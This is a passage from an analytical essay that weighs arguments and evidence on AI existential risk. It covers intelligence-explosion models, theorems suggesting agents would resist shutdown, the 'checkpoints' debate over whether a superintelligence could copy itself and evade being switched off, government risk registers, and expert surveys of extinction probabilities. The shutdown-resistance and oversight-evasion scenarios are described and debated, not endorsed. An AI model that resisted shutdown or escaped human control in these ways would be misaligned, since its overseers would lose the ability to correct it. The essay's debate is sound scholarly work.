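Thorstad then considers an opposing argument from the philosopher David Chalmers, that any rise in intelligence brings a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers gave the example of Alan Turing, who was only modestly more intelligent than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that a single case from early computing, when easy discoveries remained, is weak evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries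 were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing such machines.

The best answer to Thorstad uses his own premise that ideas get harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a model from economics in which AI systems do the research that makes AI more efficient. If A is their efficiency, then

rate of improvement = k × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

Here k is a constant, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra researchers help. λ is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way. Growth is exponential when r is exactly 1 and faster than that when r is higher. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, r is 1.3 and growth is faster than exponential even though each idea is harder to find than the last, because every improvement also adds researchers. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.9 and growth is slower than exponential. Thorstad's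 drug figures suggest that β is above zero, but to rule out an explosion in this model, he would need to show that β is at least as large as λ.

Ord agrees with Thorstad that capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the time needed to produce each new generation of AI shrinks towards zero. If every generation takes six months, there are only 20 in a decade, however large each improvement is. Ord thinks very fast growth would probably end when developers could no longer shorten this cycle.

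He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. If a system's rate of improvement is its current level multiplied by the logarithm of that level, a system that starts at 10 reaches about 520 after one unit of time and 24 million after two. Refuting the singularity in its strict sense would therefore be little comfort. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a similar argument, agreeing with Thorstad that sustained growth towards infinity is a strong assumption but adding that self-improvement could still speed up progress significantly.

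Thorstad has shown that nobody should treat an intelligence explosion as the default. But the wider case for listing AI does not depend on one. Carlsmith's six premises do not mention it, and 80,000 Hours worries about huge numbers of AI workers that would only need to be about as capable as people. Thorstad's argument counts most against scenarios in which a single system overtakes everyone else within days or months.

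### What the power-seeking theorems leave out

In his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, Thorstad argues that published estimates of many existential risks are too high. He began with Ord's figure for climate change and later turned to Carlsmith's report. Each estimate needs its own examination, because an inflated figure for climate change does not make the figure for AI wrong. Thorstad's most detailed work on AI concerns mathematical proofs that intelligent agents would seek power.

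The best known is a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simple example, an agent can enter one of two rooms, each containing several places it can go, or switch itself off for good. The agent will switch itself off if that carries the highest reward. But if the rewards are shuffled at random, the highest one usually lands in a room, because the rooms contain more places. Turner and colleagues proved that for most such shufflings the best policy keeps options open, and they took this as a sign that advanced agents would tend to resist shutdown.

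Thorstad answers with a thought experiment in which engineers replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland has more options than either room, so by the same reasoning most agents would enter it. Either they would, and the danger has an easy fix, or they would recognize the trick and stay out, in which case counting options is a poor way to predict what agents do.

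Thorstad also objects to treating shuffled rewards as real possibilities. A passer-by can help an old lady across the road, or can rob, blackmail or murder her. The harmful options outnumber the good one, but that doesn't make most passers-by dangerous, because the values people get from their upbringing aren't random. He thinks the same is true of a capable system with reasonably good training.

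This is a strong objection to the theorem. It is weaker against Ord's argument, which depends on flaws that training leaves in a system's values, not on random rewards. Experiments on real systems are needed to determine whether training does leave such flaws and how serious they are.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the most developed alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They class electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from building products and from adoption, which is slow. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

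Narayanan and Kapoor argue from this that people will keep control. An AI has power only if someone gives it an important job, and organisations will not do so until it has proved reliable in less important ones. A system that badly misunderstood its instructions would therefore fail early, while the damage was small. They accept that accidents and misuse are real dangers, but regard a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence as speculative. They would rather make society resilient than design policy around that scenario.

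In late 2025 they clarified the limits of their argument in a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who had written *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid progress. Both sides agreed that AI able to match people in all areas would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. They still disagree largely about when, or whether, such systems will arrive.

Their premise of slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies. A hospital may need years to trust a new system, but a company that builds AI can use it in its own research as soon as it works. Ord lists recent cases of AI helping to write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. A system could go wrong there before any outside organisation has had a chance to test it on small jobs.

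In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the KU Leuven philosopher Swoboda, Uuk and five colleagues examine a related claim, that people will have several chances to intervene before a superintelligence causes a disaster. They call it the "checkpoints" argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the shortest version, "don't build one." In the fuller version, people can also keep control of the energy and chips a superintelligence needs, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. According to the argument, if people can intervene at each of these points, they can prevent the disaster.

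Swoboda and colleagues think that checkpoints for stopping a superintelligence are nearly useless once it exists. Such a system would by definition plan and persuade better than people, so it could earn money, hack into weapons systems and copy itself before anyone tried to shut it down. They consider the decision whether to build it a more promising checkpoint, but developers would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and then agree to stop. An open letter in March 2023 asked for a six-month pause, and no leading AI company joined.

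The evidence about the pause is strong, and Narayanan and Kapoor have no easy answer to it. The reply about later checkpoints is less convincing, because it infers what the machine could do from the definition of superintelligence. A machine that planned better than any person would still need power stations, chip factories and people to run them, at least until robots could do that work. How long this dependence would last is an empirical question that a definition can't settle.

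The same paper discusses what it calls the "human frailty" argument, according to which AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as carelessness and greed. Because society already has good reason to fight those failings, the argument goes, nobody needs to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every possible disaster counts as somebody's failing, the advice to reduce failings is empty. To make it specific, people have to study the extreme scenarios and find out which failings matter. They also reject the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

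### Claims about what AI cannot do

Many sceptics argue more simply that AI is not capable enough. Brookings' July 2025 commentary *Are AI existential risks real*, for example, accepts that a misaligned superintelligence would be extremely dangerous but puts the problem far in the future, arguing that progress had slowed and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician.

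That last claim is out of date, because the research that Ord describes was under way within about a year of it. The commentary also cited a survey in which 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce general intelligence. They may be right, but their view is less reassuring than it seems, because developers can change their methods. Sceptics who argue from what AI cannot do have to recheck their argument with every new system, whereas Cristianini's demand for an account of how AI could cause extinction doesn't depend on how capable the systems are.

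Some sceptics' arguments do not depend on AI being weak, so better models do not refute them. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. Ord would answer that a system can understand human values without sharing them.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, now runs his own company, AMI Labs, and has argued on both grounds. In 2024 he said that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades" and that AI researchers had always been too optimistic. By September 2026, Axios was reporting his view that any probability of doom is a wild guess, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". But some of the estimates of nuclear war that RAND collected are so high that a much less likely danger could still deserve a place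 on the list.

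## The case for naming harms short of extinction

Some report writers list AI without taking a position on extinction. They name harms that people can already observe, such as a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error, or that officials can prepare for, such as a cyberattack on a water company. The Global Challenges Foundation came closer to this approach when it narrowed its AI entry to military decisions.

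The practical argument for naming harms short of extinction is that planners can do very little with a warning of extinction, as RAND found for response and recovery. A planner who learns that AI makes cyberattacks cheaper can at least hire people to defend the network.

A second argument, made by critics such as the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, is that talk of extinction is itself harmful because it draws attention and money away from people whom AI is harming now.

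### A chronic risk in the British register

On 14 July 2026 UK ministers released the *National Risk Register 2026*, the public version of an internal government assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It covers 95 risks, counting eight linked scenarios. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) describes the register as a planning tool for professionals, not a prediction.

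The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials score acute risks, which are sudden events such as floods or terrorist attacks. They score each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, considering the next two years for deliberate attacks and the next five for everything else. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen gets the top score for impact and the second-highest for likelihood, which means a chance of 5 to 25 per cent.

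AI has no such score. The UK government classes "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as a chronic risk, along with climate change and resistance to antibiotics. Chronic risks weaken the economy, security or way of life over many years, and officials assess them by a different method in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Its entry on AI is called "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)". Both phrases describe a trend without specifying its outcome.

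The government adopted the separation in 2023. According to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review*, it acted on the recommendation of a Royal Academy of Engineering report, after a review led by the Sheffield engineer Joan Cordiner.

AI still affects the scored part of the register, because the officials responsible for each acute risk have to show how chronic risks make it worse. The UK government gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can automate, making them faster and easier for less skilled attackers to carry out. Several of the seven risks added in July were cyberattacks, including attacks on water infrastructure and police systems.

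The guide's explanation of how AI fits into the register does not mention extinction, and the scoring method makes extinction hard to represent. Planners work from a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. The impact scale also stops at 5, a score for events with many deaths and high economic costs, so an event that killed everyone would score no higher than the pandemic.

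Likelihood would be a smaller obstacle, at least for someone who accepts the higher estimates. Ord's one in ten over a century, spread evenly, is about 0.5 per cent in any five years, which falls in the second-lowest band on the British scale (0.2 to 1 per cent). The superforecasters' 0.4 per cent by 2100 is less than 0.03 per cent in five years, well within the lowest band. The lack of an extinction scenario therefore reflects the register's purpose of planning for emergencies with survivors, and doesn't show that the government considers extinction impossible.

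The chronic label has a weakness, though, because some AI accidents would be sudden. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister replied that the government keeps all its risks under review and already treats AI as a chronic one (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). None of the additions the government described in July concerned a loss of control.

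Three months later, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, which can carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Officials warned that such an incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are used to. They also said they would explore legal changes to protect hospitals and utilities from threats including autonomous systems that evade human oversight.

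An incident of that kind fits the register's definition of an acute risk. Officials could write a reasonable worst case, such as an agent that disables hospital computers across the country for a week, and score it like any other risk. This is probably the best argument for naming harms short of extinction. Bostrom and Ord fear loss of control more than any other hazard, but a government can rehearse for a limited version of it without deciding whether they are right about the risk of extinction.

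### What the World Economic Forum asks, and whom

Pamlin and Armstrong complained in 2015 that the World Economic Forum published little or nothing about AI in its risk reports. The Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* lists AI as one of 33 risks and has a chapter on it.

The entry, "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies", covers "intended or unintended negative consequences" of advances in AI for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. That would include a fraud, a wave of redundancies and the end of humanity. It would also include both a sudden accident and a decline lasting decades, since the Forum does not separate acute risks from chronic ones. The Forum defines a global risk as something that would harm a significant proportion of the world's economic output, population or natural resources.

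The ranking comes from a survey, held between 12 August and 22 September 2025, of the World Economic Forum's network of people in business, government, universities, international organisations and civil society. The Forum received 1,564 responses and used 1,302, after removing duplicates and anyone who had taken less than two minutes. Of these respondents, 1,105 rated the severity of at least one risk, on a scale from 1 to 7, over the next two years and the next ten. The Forum then took a simple average of the scores.

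AI ranked 30th of the 33 risks over a two-year horizon, with an average score of 3.50, and fifth over a ten-year horizon, with 5.28. No other risk rose as far between the two lists. About one respondent in ten rated AI 6 or 7 over two years, and about half did over ten. The four risks above it on the ten-year list were extreme weather, biodiversity loss, critical changes to the Earth's natural systems, and misinformation.

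The World Economic Forum suggests that AI may rank low in the short term because respondents see its dangers as distant, or because they count them under other headings, such as armed conflict or misinformation. If the second explanation is right, the survey understates concern about AI, because misinformation ranked second in the two-year outlook and AI produces a good deal of it.

Respondents also chose the single risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. Only 4 per cent picked AI, but that placed it eighth, 22 places higher than its rank for severity over two years. The two ranks can differ because a small group of very worried people can raise a risk's rank in a count of first choices while barely changing an average.

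These numbers measure how worried the Forum's contacts are. They are not probabilities, because the Forum did not ask how likely each risk was. A respondent who fears mass unemployment and one who fears extinction might both answer 7. In 2026, the United Nations also published a survey of 1,300 people in 155 countries, and reported a sharp rise in concern about AI and other new technologies, including the concentration of power. The two surveys are evidence that worry about AI is now common well beyond the small group that first put it on the lists, but they cannot show whether the worry is justified.

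The World Economic Forum's chapter "AI at large" covers jobs, people's sense of purpose, and war. It cites one estimate that employers will create 170 million roles worldwide by 2030 and eliminate 92 million. In a gloomier estimate, AI removes up to half of entry-level office jobs in the United States within five years and raises unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. The section on war includes a version of RAND's false-alarm scenario in which another country's AI responds before any leader can act.

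The chapter calls a loss of control to AI the "ultimate threat to societies" but does not mention human extinction. In the process it describes, people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI agents and robots take over their work, even if AI improves only in small steps. The chapter accordingly recommends retraining, income support, closer monitoring of the labour market, and international minimum safety standards for military and other high-stakes systems.

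Harms short of extinction can also be speculative. The Forum's chapter describes a possible future with cities of angry unemployed professionals and a generation without purpose, and the two job estimates point in opposite directions. Such forecasts are easier to check than a forecast of extinction, because unemployment figures come out every month, but in 2026 much of the chapter was still speculation. The case for listing observable harms is stronger when the harms have already happened, and Bender and Gebru mean harms of that kind.

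### The distraction argument

Bender and Gebru became widely known for a 2021 paper that compared large language models to "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together without understanding them. When the open letter called for a six-month pause in March 2023, they and their co-authors Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply. They wrote that AI's harms are already happening and come from the people and companies that use it. Their examples were worker exploitation, the mass taking of other people's data, large amounts of synthetic text and images that reproduce prejudice, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and label machine-made content.

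Gebru had already shown how such a harm can be measured. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that classified people by sex from photographs. None misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji later repeated the test, all three companies had reduced their errors. The companies could see what to fix, and nobody had to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event.

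Other harms on the critics' list are also documented. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft he did not commit, after facial recognition software matched him to a blurred image. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than two dollars an hour labelling descriptions of violence and abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter for ChatGPT.

Critics say such cases are neglected partly because attention is limited. Politicians can hold only so many hearings, and foundations can make only so many grants. The editors of *Nature* took this view in a 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, which advised people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The House of Lords later agreed that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it would not rule out a catastrophe. *How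 could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the Lords' view, adds that neither side has paid enough attention to poorer countries such as Kenya, where misinformation campaigns had done harm before today's chatbots existed.

The other part of the explanation is companies' motives. A product that could end the world must be very powerful, so warning about it also advertises it, and presents the people who built it as the experts governments need to consult. The warning also shifts blame away from what companies have already done and onto a future machine with aims of its own.

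The charge of flattery may explain why a chief executive would sign the Statement on AI Risk, but not why specialists in pandemics and climate signed it, or why Hinton left Google that same month to speak more freely about the dangers. A warning can also be true even if a company gains from it. Swoboda and colleagues question the causal claims as well, suggesting that ChatGPT's success may account for both the rush of investment and the rise in fear.

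*Big bang, low bar* replies to *Nature* by arguing from expected losses that even an improbable disaster deserves attention if it is bad enough. Bender and Gebru could accept this and still think the danger is too improbable, or that report writers have been ignoring people they shouldn't.

The two sets of concerns also overlap. Like RAND, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) treats existing AI as something that can worsen other dangers. If misinformation leads people to refuse a vaccine, for example, the harm is observable today and might contribute to a catastrophe later. A report could list it for either reason, and the same labelling rules would help with both.

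### Testing the argument on newspaper readers

The distraction argument includes the psychological claim that reading about extinction makes people care less about discrimination. Researchers can test this in an experiment by comparing people who have read stories about extinction with people who haven't.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi, reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total from the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out patterns afterwards that support a favoured theory. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, and others read headlines about its possible benefits.

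People who read the headlines about catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate dangers than about existential ones to begin with. On this evidence, reading that AI could end humanity adds to people's worries without making them forget about problems such as biased software.

The sample was large and the result addresses the claim directly, so it should count heavily against the simplest version of the argument. But reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from following several years of news coverage, and repeated exposure could have different effects. The experiments also measured what people worry about, and someone can become more anxious about one danger without becoming less anxious about another. A ministry with a fixed budget, however, can spend more on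 one danger only by spending less on something else.

Bender and Gebru were mainly concerned with those with fixed budgets, but the study cannot show what a foundation funds, which experts a minister invites or which clauses stay in a law. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

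To test that claim, researchers would have to study institutions. They could compare grants, parliamentary hearings and draft laws from the years before and after the Statement to see whether work on discrimination shrank or merely grew more slowly than work on extinction. They would also need to rule out other causes, such as a change of government. Single cases can support either side. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests, and it also dealt with discrimination in housing and the treatment of workers. Neither concern kept the other out of the order, though the critics might say that officials had less time for each.

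### Who chose the risks

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the field more fundamentally in *Democratising Risk* (2021), arguing that a small group of scholars with similar backgrounds, values and funding sources had shaped which dangers it studies and how it defines them. Both worked in the field themselves, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

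Cremer and Kemp called the dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach". Its adherents hope technology will transform humanity, believe a world with more happy lives is better, and give great weight to people in the very distant future. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that few people hold all three views, yet the views are built into the field's central term. Bostrom's wide definition of existential catastrophe includes "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never develops the most advanced technology it could, even if people live well for a million years. Someone who doesn't share Bostrom's hopes for technology has little reason to group that outcome with extinction.

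Values can also affect which hazards researchers focus on. Those who look for a single cause that could kill everyone directly will tend to choose AI and engineered viruses over climate change, which does harm through famine, migration and conflict. Cremer and Kemp wanted more study of why societies are vulnerable, and objected to the more drastic remedies some writers had proposed, such as worldwide surveillance.

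Funding can discourage criticism. When the paper appeared, Cremer wrote that senior scholars had privately told her and Kemp that they feared losing grants if they criticised leading figures in effective altruism, the movement whose donors supported much of the field. Cremer and Kemp recommended diversifying funding, separating the study of how humanity might die out from theories about why that would be bad, and giving ordinary citizens a say in which risks to run.

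The people behind the early lists did overlap, as Cremer and Kemp's criticism would suggest. The usual reply is that a claim's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. A smoke alarm manufacturer may pay for a study of deaths in house fires, and the count may still be correct. Readers can likewise examine each of Carlsmith's six premises without knowing anything about him or who funded his work.

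That reply works better for arguments, which readers can check for themselves, than for a probability like Ord's one in ten. Readers have to take such figures largely on trust, so it matters whether the people offering them share the same assumptions and funders. This hardly matters for asteroids, because any astronomer can recalculate an orbit.

The criticism also applies to the alternatives. The Forum surveys its own network, and civil servants decide what goes into the British register. Bringing in more people, as Cremer and Kemp suggest, would help most with questions of value, such as whether extinction is so much worse than the death of half of humanity that it deserves its own list. A citizens' assembly could reasonably decide that, but it could not find out whether a misaligned system would resist being switched off.

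## Whether expert probabilities count as evidence

Most published probabilities of extinction through AI come from asking people what they think. The Global Challenges Foundation in 2015 and the Lancet Commission in 2026 both used the results of surveys or forecasting tournaments, while RAND's researchers declined to give a figure of their own. The conditions that make expert judgement reliable in some other fields are mostly missing for AI.

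### What makes a forecaster reliable

A weather forecaster who announces a 70 per cent chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and gets this feedback hundreds of times a year. Anyone can check whether it rained on about 70 per cent of the days given that forecast. Forecasting contests measure accuracy with scoring rules such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The forecaster with the lowest average score over many questions has done best.

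The Lancet Commission used estimates from superforecasters, who earned their reputation on forecasts that could be scored against outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes them as accurate "over short time horizons", which in practice means up to about two years.

Experts forecasting human extinction by 2100 have no similar case to learn from, and feedback will come too late to improve anyone's judgement. Nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast of extinction. Experts may still know something useful, but their past success in forecasting other events is weak evidence that they do.

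### What surveys have found

The 2015 table drew on results from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), which asked people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes in July 2008 for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median answer for human extinction from all causes was 19 per cent. For extinction through superintelligent AI it was 5 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 1 per cent for nuclear war. The respondents also gave 5 per cent for AI killing at least a billion people, so they too seem to have thought that an AI disaster of that size would kill everyone.

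Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results of their survey "with a grain of salt". They did not say how many people answered, and they left out blank responses, although some of those might have meant zero. If ten people wrote 5 per cent and eleven left the space blank because they thought the chance was zero, the published median would be 5 per cent when the true median was zero. The respondents were also attending a conference on catastrophes, so they were likely to take such risks seriously.

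Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed a much larger group with less reason to be worried. In October 2023 they wrote to researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) replied. The invitation described the subject only vaguely, to avoid attracting people with strong views. Some respondents answered one of three versions of a question about extinction.

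| What respondents estimated the chance of | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. Different people answered each version of the question, but Grace and colleagues had assigned them at random, so the most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Sandberg and Bostrom had warned of a similar effect, unpacking bias, in which people judge an event more likely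 when somebody spells out how it might happen.

Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave the same chance only by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

All three versions also combine extinction with disempowerment, so the 5 per cent is not an estimate of extinction alone. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that headlines in January 2024 nevertheless reported that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity.

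Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined to take part after reading the questions. He told the magazine that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already expect doom, and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. The three versions in the table don't contain that assumption, but Grace and colleagues did include it in a separate question about the long-run effects of such machines, where the median answer for outcomes as bad as extinction was also 5 per cent.

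Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part and complained that the questions encouraged "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying a mechanism. The missing mechanism is a more serious problem, because one person who answers 5 per cent may be thinking of an engineered virus and another of a robot takeover, and a reader cannot tell whether they agree.

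Dietterich's refusal also shows how such a survey can make the field look more worried than it is, if researchers who find the questions alarmist don't answer them. Katja Grace, who led the survey, and her colleagues checked for this bias and found no sign of a large effect, but they could not find out what the 85 per cent who never replied thought. Grace told Scientific American that it was still important to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a concern. Her results are good enough for that purpose. Depending on the wording, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, so serious concern is not confined to Bostrom's circle.

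The choice of sample can matter more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a question adapted from the one that produced the researchers' median of 5 per cent. Before the event began, the mean answer was 50.5 per cent and the median was between 40 and 60 per cent. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, the question differed slightly, and two years of rapid progress in AI had passed since the researchers were surveyed.

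AI researchers are also an imperfect sample. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of them were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. People who know the arguments that AI could cause extinction well tend to be those who found them convincing enough to study, so it is hard to find a group that is both well informed and impartial.

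### The 2026 survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported the survey in which experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The 272 participants went through three rounds in late 2025, and each estimated severity only for risks in areas they knew.

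The highest estimate was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people. Experts gave these a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as before, and 12 per cent if they take practical precautions. Asking about both cases improves on most surveys, because the danger from AI depends partly on what people do about it, and a single probability doesn't show whether the respondent expected them to do anything.

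The figures are still a poor guide to extinction risk, because a million deaths was enough to count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. They describe their own numbers as a summary of expert belief, not of how often such events would happen.

They also warn against combining the estimates. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85 per cent. But the risks overlap, since a single cyberattack could count under several headings, and nobody asked the experts for a combined figure.

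### The tournament of 2022 and its first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Lancet Commission used, was meant to improve on a survey. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 specialists and superforecasters exchange arguments and revise their forecasts, with prizes for accuracy and persuasion. *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the hope was to reach agreement by combining specialists' knowledge with superforecasters' skill.

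The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. The two groups differed most on AI, where the median estimate was 3 per cent among AI specialists and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. The AI specialists' own estimates varied much more than the two medians differed. A quarter of them put the chance of human extinction from AI at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less.

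Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate should have brought the participants closer together if they were weighing the evidence carefully. Their failure to converge is what we would expect from people who mainly look for support for what they already think, especially when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

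The format may explain some of the stubbornness. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, participants recalled hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Recruitment may also have widened the gap, since 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, against 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases, which suggests that their answers reflected their general outlook as well as their knowledge of AI.

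By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. Four questions concerned AI's performance on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by then, and specialists 8.6 per cent.

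Forecasts about harder mathematics have varied widely. In 2023 Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to take 27 years to reach an even chance of solving long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of one expert panel put the chance of AI solving such a problem by 2040 at 81 per cent, while another quarter put it at 30 per cent.

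The specialists were less wrong about AI's progress, but the results don't support the conclusion that they are also more accurate about extinction. The four AI questions were closely related, and a single unexpected improvement in language models could account for most of the error. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple prediction that nothing would change. The most accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction risk than the least accurate.

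Anyone who thought extinction unlikely because powerful AI was a long way off should be less confident after these results. But someone who expected powerful AI soon and thought people would keep control of it has no such reason to change their estimate, because winning a gold medal in mathematics isn't evidence about whether people can control AI.

### How five answers become one

Even if the individual answers are sound, somebody has to combine them. Suppose five experts put the chance of extinction at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 per cent. There are at least three common ways to summarise their answers:

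- The mean is their sum divided by five: 61.11 / 5 = 12.2 per cent.
- The median is the middle answer, 1 per cent.
- The geometric mean is the fifth root of their product: (0.01 × 0.1 × 1 × 10 × 50)^(1/5) = 0.5^(1/5), or about 0.9 per cent.

A report could therefore use the same five answers to state that experts put the chance of extinction at one in eight, or that they put it below 1 per cent.

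The mean depends mostly on the highest answer. Without the expert who said 50 per cent, it drops to 2.8 per cent. The geometric mean is much more sensitive to low answers. If the most optimistic expert changed their answer from 0.01 to 0.0001 per cent, the mean would hardly move, but the geometric mean would fall to about 0.35 per cent. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero.

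The best average to use depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the five is right and each is equally likely to be the one, the overall chance of extinction is the mean, 12.2 per cent. If all five are roughly estimating the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the median or the geometric mean is better. Nobody knows which description is closer to the truth for AI.

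Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that means are misleading when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, and arrives at a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. In a later discussion of the essay, *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates accepted that there was also a reasonable case for the simple mean. Since the choice of method can change the result more than tenfold, a report that prints only one summary figure leaves out most of what the experts said. It would do better to print the whole range and state how it combined the answers.

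### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no method of combining answers can make these estimates reliable. They think a government must be able to justify restricting people's freedom, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

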